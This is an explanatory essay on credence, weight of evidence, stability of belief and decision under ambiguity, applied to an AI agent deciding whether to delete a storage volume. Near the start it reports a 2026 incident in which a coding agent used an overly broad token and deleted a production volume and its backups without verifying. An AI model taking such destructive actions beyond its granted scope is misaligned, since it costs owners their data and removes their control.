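# How an AI system should weigh strong and weak knowledge before acting

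## Basic ideas about belief, evidence and action

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems increasingly act on their own conclusions, which may be false. A system may be confident because it has a great deal of evidence, or because it has one hint that points firmly in one direction. Whether that difference should change what the system does is a question in epistemology (the philosophy of knowledge and belief) and decision theory (the study of rational choice), and researchers have recently begun to study it by experiment.

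An AI maintenance agent working to reduce a company's cloud-storage bill might find a storage volume (a rented block of disk space) that looks unused. Deleting it would save a little money each month, but if somebody still needs the data, deleting it could cost far more than the agent will ever save. In one case, the agent's only evidence is the volume's name, `test-copy-old`. In another, the name is a meaningless string, but the agent has read ninety days of access logs, and the volume's owner has told it that the data can be deleted. The agent could be 95% sure that the volume is unused in both cases, but in the first, its confidence rests entirely on a guess about somebody's naming habits.

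Something close to the first version happened in April 2026. According to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, a coding agent was working in a staging environment (a test copy of a live system) when it hit a problem with its credentials. It tried to fix the problem with an access token that turned out to have broad permissions on the cloud platform Railway, and a single call deleted a storage volume with no confirmation step. The backups were deleted too, because they were on the same volume as the live data. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that the agent's later account was that it had guessed instead of verifying. That account is generated text like the rest of the agent's output, so it is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. Abdelwahab reports on Railway's own blog that the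 company recovered the database. Railway (2026) has since given customers 48 hours to undo any volume deletion made through its programming interface, whereas the maintenance agent's deletions in the story are final.

### Credence, evidence and Bayes' rule

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability from 0 to 1. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, a person who is 80% confident of something has a credence of 0.8 in it. Bayesian epistemology has two main rules for credences. First, at any one time they must obey the laws of probability, so the credence that the volume is unused and the credence that somebody still uses it must add up to 1. Second, when new evidence comes in, the believer must reduce to 0 the credences in possibilities the evidence rules out and scale up the others proportionally so that they sum to 1 again.

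A well-known argument for the first rule uses betting. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation, and will buy any bet priced at their credence. They pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. They have spent $105 to collect exactly $100, so they lose $5 whether or not the claim is true. The argument assumes that willingness to bet reflects belief, which isn't always so. Someone who hates the anxiety of gambling may be right to turn down a cheap bet on a near-certainty. An agent's actions are therefore only a rough guide to its credence.

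Evidence for a claim is anything that ought to raise one's credence in it on being learned; evidence against the claim ought to lower it. The likelihood ratio measures how far. It is the probability of finding the evidence E if the hypothesis H is true, divided by the probability of finding it if H is false:

$$LR = \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \neg H)}$$

Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability of a claim divided by the probability of its negation. A credence of 0.8 is odds of 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1. The rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) derives in several equivalent forms, is then a single multiplication:

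$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times LR$$

The prior odds are the odds before the evidence and the posterior odds are the odds after it.

In the first version of the story, suppose four in five of the volumes on the agent's list are unused, so the prior odds that a volume is unused are 4 to 1. Suppose also that half of all unused volumes have names like `test-copy-old`, compared with one in ten of the volumes still in use. The likelihood ratio is 0.5 / 0.1 = 5, so the posterior odds are 4 × 5 = 20 to 1, which is a credence of 20/21, or about 0.95. Counting volumes gives the same result. Of 100 volumes, 80 are unused and 40 of those have such a name, while 20 are in use and 2 of those do, so the odds are 40 to 2, or 20 to 1.

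In the second version the prior odds are again 4 to 1, but the evidence is more mixed. The logs show no writes in ninety days, which (say) is ten times as likely for an unused volume as for one in use. They also show one recent read by an unidentified process, which is eight times as likely for a volume in use. The owner's word is four times as likely if the volume really is unused. Together that makes 10 × 1/8 × 4 = 5, and the posterior odds come out at 20 to 1 once more. (Multiplying the ratios like this is only legitimate if the items are independent of one another once we fix whether the volume is in use. An owner who had merely glanced at the same logs would add much less.)

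The two agents have the same credence but reached it from very different amounts of information. The first agent has not opened the logs, which could still raise or lower its credence a lot, while the second has already counted them. Philosophers use "weight of evidence" to mean how much relevant evidence there is, as distinct from which way it points. Odds don't measure this weight. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's urn example, a person who went by proportions alone would give odds of 3 to 1 on red after 750 red balls in 1,000 draws, and the same odds after three red balls in four draws.

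People can also easily confuse how far a piece of evidence moves a credence with where the credence ends up. The same entry gives the example of a randomly chosen American alive on 1 January 2000, whose probability of dying during that year was about 0.0087. Learning that the person was 75 or older multiplies the odds of death by about ten, but the probability rises only to 0.082. The maintenance agent could make the same mistake with a list in which only one volume in ten was unused. The name `test-copy-old` would still have a likelihood ratio of 5, but the posterior odds would be 5 to 9 and the credence about 0.36.

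Much therefore depends on the prior, and Bayesians disagree about what makes a prior acceptable. Subjective Bayesians allow any coherent prior, which at a minimum means one that obeys the laws of probability. Objective Bayesians also require the prior to be free from bias, which roughly means spreading credence evenly over certain possibilities unless there is a reason not to. The maintenance agent's prior of four in five is easy to choose because it is a frequency that someone counted. An agent that meets a kind of volume nobody has tallied has no such number.

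### Expected utility

The expected utility of an act is the average value (utility) of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the probability that the act will lead to it. According to expected utility theory, a rational agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates expected utility with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Carrying the umbrella has a utility of 5 in any weather. Leaving it at home has a utility of 0 if it rains and 10 if it doesn't, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, and the walker should take the umbrella. If the utilities are instead 4 for carrying the umbrella, 2 for getting wet and 8 for staying dry without it, the outcomes rank in the same order, but leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 4.4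 and is now the better choice. The right choice therefore depends on how much better or worse the outcomes are, as well as on their order. Similarly, the credence an agent needs before it deletes anything, its action threshold, depends on how bad a mistaken deletion would be.

An act's expected utility depends only on the probabilities and utilities of its outcomes. The two maintenance agents agree on both, so deleting the volume right now has the same expected utility for each of them. If the first agent should hold back, the reason must be something other than the expected utility of deleting now. One possible reason is that the first agent can still read the logs before deciding, whereas the second has already done so. A single number may also be a poor summary of what the first agent knows.

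### Language models and two readings of their confidence

Most current agents run on a large language model. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. In the book's example, a model given "So long and thanks for" assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To write text, a program picks a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the string, and runs the model again on the longer string. (Strictly, the model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Developers first train the model on large amounts of text, adjusting its weights, the numbers inside it, whenever it predicts badly. They then train it further to follow instructions, to produce answers that people prefer, and to reason through problems whose answers a program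 can check.

A language model also answers questions by repeatedly predicting the next word. After "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?" a good model gives "Charles" a high probability, and "Darwin" a high probability after that. These probabilities apply to words, whereas a credence is a degree of belief in a claim. Researchers have two main ways of trying to measure something like a credence in a model.

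The first method is to ask the model how confident it is, and the answer it gives is called its verbal confidence. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, follows each answer with another message to the same model, "Provide the probability that your guess is correct", and accepts only a number between 0 and 1.

The second is to compute a figure from the probabilities the model gives to its possible next words. This is log-probability confidence, so called because software usually handles these probabilities as logarithms. There is more than one recipe. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, take the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, so that long answers don't score low just for being long. An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 scores √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation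 in Large Language Models* instead has the model judge its own answer true or false and looks at the first token of its reply:

$$\hat{c} = \frac{P(\text{True})}{P(\text{True}) + P(\text{False})}$$

If the model gives "True" a probability of 0.57 and "False" 0.03, the confidence is 0.95.

Both readings have known weaknesses. The probability of an answer's words depends partly on phrasing. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, point out that "Paris" and "It's Paris" are equally correct answers when a model is asked for the capital of France, though each requires different predictions about the next word. A model that is quite certain of the fact may therefore still split its probability between wordings. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) criticizes token probabilities more generally for mixing variation in language with real uncertainty about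 meaning. The True-or-False recipe largely avoids this problem. Verbal confidence has a different one. According to *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026), the stated figure may reflect a style of talking that the model picked up in training.

The confidence a model states apparently reflects more than its token probabilities. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, found that the internal state of Google's Gemma 3 27B just after an answer explains a good deal of the variation in stated confidence that token log-probabilities leave unexplained. Stated confidence and token probabilities can therefore differ for the same answer.

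The log-probability reading also depends on how it is taken. Kim and Kang kept each answer the same and changed only the text before it, across five open models and four sets of questions. The average token score was 0.149 when the answer followed the bare question, and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the change reversed which of the two readings better matched the share of answers that were right. The five models are small by current standards, with seven to nine billion parameters, but the effect also appeared in four larger models of up to 72 billion. Readers therefore can't make much of a report that a model is "95% confident" unless they know how the confidence was measured.

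Even a perfect reading would be a single number, which doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. Either method could give 0.95 both for a model that has seen only the name `test-copy-old` and for a model that has seen the logs and the owner's message.

### From language model to agent

A language model becomes an agent when developers let its output start other programs. Jurafsky and Martin describe the technical change as small. Actions such as a search or a database query join the tokens that the model can generate, and surrounding software carries them out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the tools and the code that connects them to the model "scaffolding". ReAct, a common design, runs in a loop. The model writes out some reasoning, issues an action, and receives the result as text, which it uses in the next round.

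In one round, the maintenance agent's model might write that the volume may be unused and request the access logs. The scaffolding fetches the logs and adds them to the model's context, the text from which it predicts, so the next prediction depends on ninety days of records as well as the volume's name. The agent gets new evidence during a task through this growing context, while the model's weights stay the same. The agent could also have issued the delete command in the first round, since that too is a short string of tokens. The probability that the model gives to those tokens is not its credence that the volume is unused. A model may be very likely to write the command simply because it was told to free up space.

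Mistakes of this kind are harder to catch than wrong answers in a chat window, because people have less opportunity to step in before an autonomous agent causes harm (*International AI Safety Report 2026*). But an agent can also respond to its own uncertainty. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that use a measure of uncertainty to decide whether to abstain, call a tool or ask the user a question.

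### Two things called ambiguity

"Ambiguity" can mean two different problems, and an agent can run into both in one job. Decision theorists use the word for not knowing the probabilities themselves. The maintenance agent knew that four in five volumes on its list were unused. Without that count, or any idea of how often people give such names to volumes they still need, it would have no good basis for choosing a probability of 0.95 over 0.7. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), a companion entry on rivals to expected utility, lists imprecise probabilities among four major challenges to the theory. As usually stated, expected utility theory requires one definite probability for each possibility.

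In work on language models, "ambiguity" more often refers to uncertainty about what someone meant. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, someone asks for "the box" in a room with two boxes, and the listener replies, "Which one?" Citing a 2024 study, they add that language models tend to avoid asking such questions and so make wrong assumptions about what users want. Zhang and colleagues list ambiguous queries and gaps in a model's knowledge as separate sources of an agent's confusion.

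From here on, *ambiguity* has only the decision theorists' meaning, and an *underspecified instruction* is a request that leaves out or leaves open something needed to carry it out. The two call for different remedies. If the company tells its agent to "delete the old test volume" and there are two of them, the agent can know exactly which volumes are in use and still not know which one the company meant. *Confidence over Time* (2026) classes the case where one prompt has several valid responses as irreducible uncertainty, because it would remain even with unlimited training data and a perfect model. More training data wouldn't remove it, but the person who gave the instruction can usually clear it up in a sentence. With ambiguity, there may be nobody who can answer. The owner of a volume can say which one she meant without knowing how often volumes like it turn out to matter.

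## What makes knowledge strong or weak

The two maintenance agents are equally confident that the volume is unused, but one has only a name as evidence, while the other has ninety days of logs and the owner's word. The first seems to have weak knowledge and the second strong, but philosophers already use these words for other distinctions. Norman Malcolm separated a strong sense of "know" from a weak one by how the speaker would treat evidence against the claim. Alvin Goldman and Erik Olsson count any true belief as weak knowledge, regardless of how the believer came to hold it. Neither distinction captures the difference between the two agents, but both help in working out one that does.

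### Malcolm's two senses of "know"

On Malcolm's account in *Knowledge and Belief* (1952), knowing takes both a reason and confidence. He imagines friends planning a walk. One proposes Cascadilla gorge, another objects that it is probably dry at this time of year, and the first says that there will be water. Suppose there is. If he had no particular reason for saying so, Malcolm thinks we would say that he thought so and was right, but not that he knew. If he had pointed out that it rained three days ago and that water usually flows for at least that long after rain, we would be inclined to say that he knew. If he gave the same reason but added that he didn't feel absolutely sure, Malcolm thinks he didn't know.

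In two more versions, the walker says he knows there will be water because he saw plenty of it that morning. If the friends find water, he knew it, but if they find the gorge dry, he only believed it. Verhaegh (2025), in *Justified True Belief*, a history of this period in epistemology, points out that the two versions differ only in whether the gorge is dry. The walker has the same evidence and confidence in both, so he can't tell which version he is in by examining his own state of mind.

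These are claims in the weak sense of "know". Someone who knows in this sense is willing to let further inquiry decide whether the claim is true, and here the friends can walk to the gorge and look. Someone who knows in the strong sense would count nothing as disproof. Malcolm's example is his claim to know that there is an ink-bottle in front of him. As Borges (2015) explains in *On synchronic dogmatism*, Malcolm holds that he could properly stick to this claim even when faced with evidence that no ink-bottle is there.

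A. D. Woozley, an Oxford philosopher, objected to Malcolm's confidence condition in 1953. He thought Malcolm had confused knowing with claiming to know. It would be odd for someone to claim to know a thing while feeling unsure of it, but a nervous student who answers every exam question correctly knows the answers even if she says she is very unsure of them. For Woozley, knowing is a disposition to act and answer in certain ways, and it doesn't require a feeling of certainty. If he is right, a language model that has learned to talk cautiously may be more reliable than its stated confidence suggests.

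The other reply is an argument against the strong sense. Saul Kripke gave it in a 1972 lecture that he published only in 2011. His target was the view that knowledge requires eliminating every possibility of error, and he had Malcolm's ink-bottle passage in mind. *Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* (2016) sets out the steps, which are roughly these:

1. A person knows some claim.
2. Any evidence against a true claim is misleading, meaning that it leads to a false conclusion.
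3. The person knows this too, and so can deduce that any evidence against the claim is misleading.
4. Anyone who knows that a kind of action leads to a result they want above all to avoid should resolve now not to take it.
5. The person wants above all to avoid gaining a false belief or losing a true one, and accepting evidence against the claim would have one of those results.
6. So the person should resolve now not to be influenced by any evidence against the claim.

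Borges shows how bad this conclusion is with the example of his bicycle, which he knows is chained to a fence in his backyard. By Kripke's argument, he should resolve now to disregard a neighbour who calls to say she saw no bicycle there, his wife when she can't see it through the back window, and the police when they find it on the outskirts of town with his phone number on it.

Philosophers disagree about which step of Kripke's argument fails. Gilbert Harman answered that someone who meets evidence against a claim stops knowing that the evidence is misleading, so the police call would remove the knowledge that was supposed to justify ignoring it. Borges thinks this doesn't fully answer Kripke, whose conclusion is about a resolution the person makes before any call comes in. Borges argues that knowing a claim gives a person a reason to treat counterevidence as misleading only if they also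 know that they know it, and that even this may not be enough.

*Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* instead accepts the conclusion, at least for people who care only about keeping true beliefs and avoiding false ones. Part of the defence is that "should" has an objective sense, which depends on the facts whether or not the person can see them. In this sense, a gravely ill woman should drink from a cup that holds a cure, even if she has no idea what is in it. That may make the conclusion less strange, but an agent can't follow advice that depends on facts it has no access to. *dogmatism and dogmatism* makes the more practical point that people's attitude to evidence depends on what they *think* they know, which may be false.

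A maintenance agent with a rule to ignore evidence against whatever it knows would also ignore evidence against what it mistakenly thinks it knows. If it had concluded that a volume was unused and then saw a program writing to it every hour, it would follow the rule and delete the volume anyway. Refusing to count anything as disproof is therefore a poor model of strong knowledge for an agent, even if it may suit cases like the ink-bottle.

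### Goldman and Olsson's weak knowledge

Goldman and Olsson (2009), in *Reliabilism and the Value of Knowledge*, argue that in one sense "know" simply means "believe truly". They borrow an example from John Hawthorne. If someone asks how many people in a room know that Vienna is the capital of Austria, we count everyone who has that information, even a person who heard it from somebody they knew to be untrustworthy, and we consider the rest ignorant of it.

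Their argument turns this into a principle. For any true claim *p* and any person *S*,

$$S \text{ doesn't know } p \iff S \text{ is ignorant of } p$$

Suppose that knowledge required justification as well as true belief, and that anyone who doesn't know a fact is ignorant of it. Then someone who believed on bad grounds that Vienna is the capital of Austria would be ignorant of that fact. Goldman and Olsson think this plainly misdescribes a person who has the right answer. If not knowing a fact does mean being ignorant of it, knowledge in this sense can't require more than true belief.

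An opponent could insist that a person with a badly grounded belief really is ignorant. Goldman and Olsson reply that this would be a misleading use of the word, so their argument depends a good deal on the reader's ear for English. Malcolm's ear told him something else about the gorge, where the walker with a lucky hunch believed truly and still didn't know. Both judgments can be right if "know" has several senses, and Goldman and Olsson do accept a stronger one. (Isaac Levi and Crispin Sartwell don't: for them, "know" only ever means "believe truly".)

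Goldman and Olsson use "strong knowledge" to mean true belief that meets further conditions. They defend process reliabilism, which requires the belief to have been produced by a reliable process. Most reliabilists add a condition to exclude cases like those Edmund Gettier described in 1963, in which a person has good reasons for a true belief but is right only by luck.

Critics of reliabilism ask why a true belief is better for having come from a reliable source. The question goes back to Plato's *Meno*, in which a person with a true belief about where Larissa is seems as likely to get there as a person who knows. Linda Zagzebski compares a true belief to a good cup of espresso, which tastes no better for having come from a reliable machine. The argument is that a belief's truth "swamps" any value that a reliable source might add.

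Goldman and Olsson's answer, which *In Defense of the Conditional Probability Solution to the Swamping Problem* (2009) takes up again, is that someone who has reached one truth by a reliable process is more likely to reach others than someone who was merely right once, because the process will usually still be available next time. Suppose one maintenance agent judges volumes by their names and another reads their logs. If both are right about today's volume, they will free the same amount of space, but over several hundred volumes the one that reads logs should make fewer mistakes.

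### A working sense for an agent

From here on, *strong knowledge* means a belief that has ample, independent support and that further evidence is unlikely to overturn. *Weak knowledge* means a belief that has thin support and that further evidence could easily overturn, though its credence may be high. Most beliefs fall in between. Ample support is close to what John Maynard Keynes called the weight of evidence, and resistance to being overturned is close to resilience, which is how little further evidence would change a credence. Independence matters because repeated evidence can be mistaken for additional evidence, as with the owner who had only glanced at the same logs.

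This usage stretches the word "knowledge" because it doesn't require truth. Suppose the second agent reads the logs, hears from the owner, and deletes a volume that a yearly tax program turns out to need. The agent was wrong, but it had strong knowledge in the working sense. Malcolm would say that it didn't know, and so would Goldman and Olsson. If the first agent guesses from the name and happens to be right, Goldman and Olsson can call its belief weak knowledge because it is true. In the working sense, the belief is weak knowledge whether or not it is true.

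An agent needs a standard that it can apply before it acts. It can't apply truth directly, because it can only tell its true beliefs from its false ones by looking at what supports them. It can review what it has checked, whether two of its sources are really the same source, and which easy checks it has skipped. Even on the view that people should act only on what they know, an agent would have to judge whether it knew something in much the same way.

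### Is strong knowledge just high credence?

The Lockean thesis, named after John Locke, says that a rational person believes a claim exactly when their credence in it is at or above some threshold. If strength were only a matter of credence, a high enough threshold would pick out the strong beliefs, which would be simpler than weighing other factors too.

The two maintenance agents are already evidence against this, since they have the same credence but very different support. Goldman and Olsson, making a different point, describe a case with an even wider gap. John believes he will get lung cancer because he read tea leaves that said so. He is also a heavy smoker, so his belief may well be likely to be true, even though his method of reaching it is worthless.

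The Lockean thesis has trouble even with plain belief. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner, the credence that ticket 1 will lose is 0.999, so a Lockean with a threshold of 0.99 believes that it will lose, and believes the same of every other ticket. If beliefs are closed under conjunction, meaning that someone who believes two claims also believes both together, the Lockean must then believe that every ticket will lose, while also being certain that one will win. This is the lottery paradox, which Henry Kyburg published in 1961. If the threshold is raised to 0.9999, the paradox still arises in a bigger lottery. A threshold of exactly 1 would avoid it, but then the Lockean could believe hardly anything about the world.

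David Makinson's preface paradox is similar but has no lottery in it. A careful author publishes a book of 300 claims and believes each one. She also knows that long books nearly always contain mistakes, and writes in the preface that this one surely does too. She seems perfectly reasonable, yet her beliefs can't all be true. If her credence in each claim is 0.99 and the claims are independent, her credence that the book has no mistakes is

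$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$$

and she should expect about three errors. An agent that has judged 300 volumes unused, each with a credence of 0.99, is in the same position. It may be reasonable to treat any one of them as unused, but anyone who reads the list as a whole should assume that it probably includes a few volumes somebody needs.

In both paradoxes, the credences are consistent. The contradiction appears only when someone turns them into outright beliefs and combines them. Some philosophers therefore reject closure under conjunction, so that the author may believe each claim without believing that all of them are true. Others reject the Lockean thesis. They say that high credence isn't enough for belief, and that nobody should therefore believe outright that ticket 1 will lose.

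It is hard for an agent to avoid the issue by working only with credences throughout a long task. When an agent writes "volume 17 is unused" into its context and reads the sentence back twenty steps later, the sentence has no credence attached. The agent may then combine it with similar sentences, which is what produced the paradoxes.

### Leitgeb's stability theory

According to the philosopher Staffel, Leitgeb (2014) wants to reconcile three assumptions in *The Stability Theory of Belief*: rational beliefs are consistent and closed under conjunction, rational credences obey the laws of probability, and the Lockean thesis is true. Leitgeb proposes that a rational belief rests on a stably high credence, one that stays above a threshold whatever the believer learns, as long as the new information is compatible with the belief. He also lets the Lockean threshold vary with context.

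When there are finitely many possibilities, each with some positive probability, and stability means staying above one half, there is an easy test. A set of possibilities *X* is stable if each possibility in it is more probable than everything outside it put together:

$$P(w) > P(\text{not } X) \quad \text{for every possibility } w \text{ in } X$$

To see why this works, suppose the believer gets the evidence compatible with *X* that lowers the credence in *X* the most. This evidence rules out all of *X* except its least probable member, and rules out nothing outside *X*. If that member is still more probable than everything outside *X* combined, the credence in *X* stays above one half.

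Suppose the maintenance agent assigns a credence of 0.6 to the volume being left over from a finished test, 0.3 to it being an out-of-date backup, and 0.1 to a live program still reading from it.

| Set | Least probable member | Total outside | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 0.6 | 0.4 | Yes |
| Backup | 0.3 | 0.7 | No |
| Live | 0.1 | 0.9 | No |
| Test or backup | 0.3 | 0.1 | Yes |
| Test or live | 0.1 | 0.3 | No |
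| Backup or live | 0.1 | 0.6 | No |

The set of all three is also stable, because nothing is outside it. The agent can take any stable set as its strongest belief, and it then also believes whatever follows from that set. If it takes "test or backup", it believes that no live program reads from the volume. If it then learns that the volume isn't left over from a test, its credence in "test or backup" drops from 0.9 to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75, which is still above one half. The same information would lower its credence in "test or live" from 0.7 to 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, so "test or live" is not stable, even though it starts out more probable than "test" alone, which is stable.

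The Lockean thesis also holds here. If the agent's strongest belief is "test", it believes exactly the claims with a credence of at least 0.6. The threshold rises to 0.9 if its strongest belief is "test or backup". As Staffel notes, Leitgeb leaves open how a context fixes the threshold. This matters for an agent because a belief with a credence of only 0.6 can be stable, and few people would want an agent to delete a company's data based on it.

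In the fair lottery, each ticket has a probability of 1/1,000 of winning. If a set of possible winners leaves out at least one ticket, no ticket in the set is more likely to win than the omitted tickets combined, because even one omitted ticket is just as likely to win. So no set smaller than the whole is stable, and the agent can't believe that any particular ticket will lose. This result also makes sense because new evidence could sharply lower the agent's credence that a ticket will lose. The credence that ticket 7 will lose is 0.999, but it drops to one half if the organizers announce that the winner is either ticket 7 or ticket 12.

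### How the possibilities are divided up

The main objection to Leitgeb's theory is that what a person may believe depends on how finely they divide up the possibilities. Suppose that, in the earlier example of the volume, somebody in another building tosses a fair coin. If the agent takes the coin into account, its three possibilities become six, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.3, 0.15, 0.15, 0.05 and 0.05. "Test" now consists of the two at 0.3, and it is no longer stable because each is less probable than the 0.4 outside it. "Test or backup" is still stable, because its least probable members, at 0.15, are each more probable than the 0.1 outside it. A second coin reduces the least probable members to 0.075, so "test or backup" is no longer stable either. Only the full set is now stable, so the agent has lost every belief it had about the volume because of two unrelated coins.

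*Stability and Scepticism in the Modelling of Doxastic States* argues that the theory may be too sceptical for real life. The preface paradox illustrates how sceptical it can be. If the author distinguishes every combination of true and false among her 300 claims, the strongest thing she can believe about them is that at least one is true. She can't believe that at least two are true, because the 300 ways for exactly one to be true are together more probable than any single way for exactly two to be true. So she can't believe any particular claim in her book, although her credence in each is 0.99.

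Leitgeb accepts that belief depends on how the possibilities are divided, and replies that people divide them according to the question they are trying to answer. Someone who wonders which ticket will win is considering 1,000 possibilities and shouldn't believe of any ticket that it will lose. Someone who only wonders whether ticket 7 will win is considering two, with probabilities of 0.001 and 0.999, and may believe that it will lose. The author can likewise believe each claim when she considers it separately. On this view the coins don't matter, because someone asking about the volume isn't asking about them.

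The reply is plausible for a person with one question in mind. It is less reassuring for an agent working through a long list, because closure under conjunction holds only within a single context. The agent may ask about each of 300 volumes in turn and properly believe each time that the volume is unused, but it can't combine those beliefs into the belief that all 300 are unused. Its notes won't show that each line answered a separate question.

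The division of possibilities can also help to bring out the difference between the two maintenance agents. If the only possibilities are "unused" at 0.95 and "in use" at 0.05, both agents have a stable belief that the volume is unused. But the first agent hasn't opened the logs, so let its possibilities include what they might show. Suppose that 2% of unused volumes and 90% of volumes in use have had recent writes. Its credences are then:

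| | No recent writes | Recent writes |
|---|---|---|
| Unused | 0.931 | 0.019 |
| In use | 0.005 | 0.045 |

"Unused" is no longer stable, because the less probable of its two cases, unused but with recent writes, has a probability of 0.019, which is lower than the 0.05 probability that the volume is in use. If the agent found recent writes in the logs, its credence that the volume was unused would fall from 0.95 to about 0.3. The smallest stable set is "unused, with no recent writes", at 0.931. The first agent hasn't read the logs, so it can believe that the volume is unused only if it also believes that they contain no recent writes. The second agent's belief stays stable because it has read the logs and ruled out every result except the one it found.

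Stability also differs from strength in the working sense. The belief that ticket 7 will lose rests on known odds and has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, so it could count as strong knowledge even though it fails Leitgeb's test when all the tickets are considered. The test's result also depends on which further evidence the possibilities include. If another team might be using the volume without leaving a trace in the logs, and the second agent hasn't asked them, the agent's belief could also become unstable when the possibilities include the team's answer.

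## The weight of evidence and unknown odds

In 1921, John Maynard Keynes distinguished the weight of evidence, which is how much of it there is, from its balance, which is how far it favours a claim over its negation. The balance determines how probable the claim is. New relevant evidence can raise or lower that probability, but it always adds weight.

### Two urns

Hill (2019), in *Confidence in Belief, Weight of Evidence and Uncertainty Reporting*, illustrates the distinction between the balance and the weight of evidence with two urns that contain only black and white balls. Somebody drew two balls from the small-sample urn, putting each one back, and one was black. They also made a million draws from the large-sample urn, and half were black. The balance of evidence about the next ball is the same for both urns, but the weight of evidence is far greater for the large-sample urn.

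The numbers are easy to work out if the share of black balls could be anything from 0 to 1, with every share equally likely before the first draw. (Hill's urns hold 100 balls each, which would limit the share to whole percentages.) After *n* draws, *b* of them black, the credence that the next ball will be black is

$$c = \frac{b+1}{n+2}$$

This gives 2/4 for the small-sample urn and 500,001/1,000,002 for the large-sample urn, so both credences are exactly 1/2. The difference lies in what the person knows about the make-up of each urn. The standard deviation of the share of black balls measures how widely their credence is still spread over its possible values:

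$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{c(1-c)}{n+3}}$$

The standard deviation for the proportion of black balls is about 0.22 for the small-sample urn and 0.0005 for the large-sample urn. The small-sample urn could easily be 30% or 70% black, but for the large-sample urn even 49% is twenty standard deviations from the mean. If the next ball drawn from each urn is black, the credence that the following ball will also be black rises to 0.6 for the small-sample urn and about 0.5000005 for the large-sample urn.

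The philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed a measure of this resistance to change, called resilience. A credence's resilience is 1 minus the largest change that any item on a given list of possible evidence would make to it. If the only new evidence is one more draw, the credence of 1/2 has a resilience of 0.9 for the small-sample urn and 0.9999995 for the large-sample urn. The philosopher James Joyce later argued that weighty evidence typically makes a credence resilient, whether the credence is high or low.

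Resilience depends on which possible evidence is on the list. The maintenance agent that knows only the volume's name has a resilience of about 0.35 with respect to reading the logs, because finding recent writes would lower its credence from 0.95 to about 0.3. Leitgeb's stability test depends on a similar list, but requires only that the credence stay above a threshold.

More evidence can raise σ, so σ is not a reliable measure of weight, even though it usually shrinks as draws accumulate. Using σ this way resembles a shortcut that Keynes warned against. Suppose ten draws from a new urn are all black. The credence in black is then 11/12, or about 0.92, with a σ of 0.077. If the eleventh ball is white, the credence falls to 0.85 and σ rises to 0.096, so the person is less sure what is in the urn despite having more evidence.

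Keynes also thought that people can compare weights only in certain cases, most clearly when one body of evidence contains all of the other and something more. The agent with the name, the logs and the owner's word plainly has more evidence than an agent with the name alone. But there may be no answer to whether ninety days of logs outweigh an owner's word. Philosophers still have no accepted formal measure of weight, as Peden (2018) points out in *Imprecise probability and the measurement of Keynes’s 'Weight of arguments'*.

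Keynes was also unsure whether weight mattered much in practice. He accepted that someone who knows little and could learn more should often do so, but he could find no principle for when to stop. He returned to the idea in his *General Theory*. *Keynesian Uncertainty and the Weight of Arguments* (1990) quotes his advice there against relying heavily on "very uncertain" matters when forming expectations, and his footnote explaining that he didn't mean "very improbable" ones.

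### Ellsberg's choices

A bet on black has the same expected utility with either of Hill's urns, so expected utility theory gives no reason to prefer one to the other. Many people prefer one anyway, and Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, used this preference to challenge the theory.

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) described two urns, one with 50 red and 50 black balls and the other with 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio. Most of the people he asked didn't mind which colour they bet on, but they preferred to draw from the known urn whichever colour it was. If their choices reflected probabilities, they would have to think each colour more probable in the known urn than in the unknown one, which is impossible because the two probabilities add up to 1 in each urn. A small sample from the unknown urn, such as one red ball and one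 black, made people only somewhat less reluctant to use it.

His better-known example has a single urn of 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. People choose between bets I and II, and then between bets III and IV.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
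| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

The most common answers were I over II and IV over III. Let *r*, *b* and *y* be a person's credences in red, black and yellow. Every bet has the same two prizes, so someone who maximizes expected utility takes whichever bet is more likely to win:

$$\text{I over II:}\quad r > b \qquad\qquad \text{IV over III:}\quad b + y > r + y, \ \text{ so } \ b > r$$

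No values of *r*, *b* and *y* satisfy both. The choices also break what the statistician Leonard Savage called the sure-thing principle: if two options have the same result in some case, that result shouldn't affect the choice between them. A yellow ball pays $0 under both I and II, and $100 under both III and IV. Without the yellow column, choosing between I and II is the same as choosing between III and IV.

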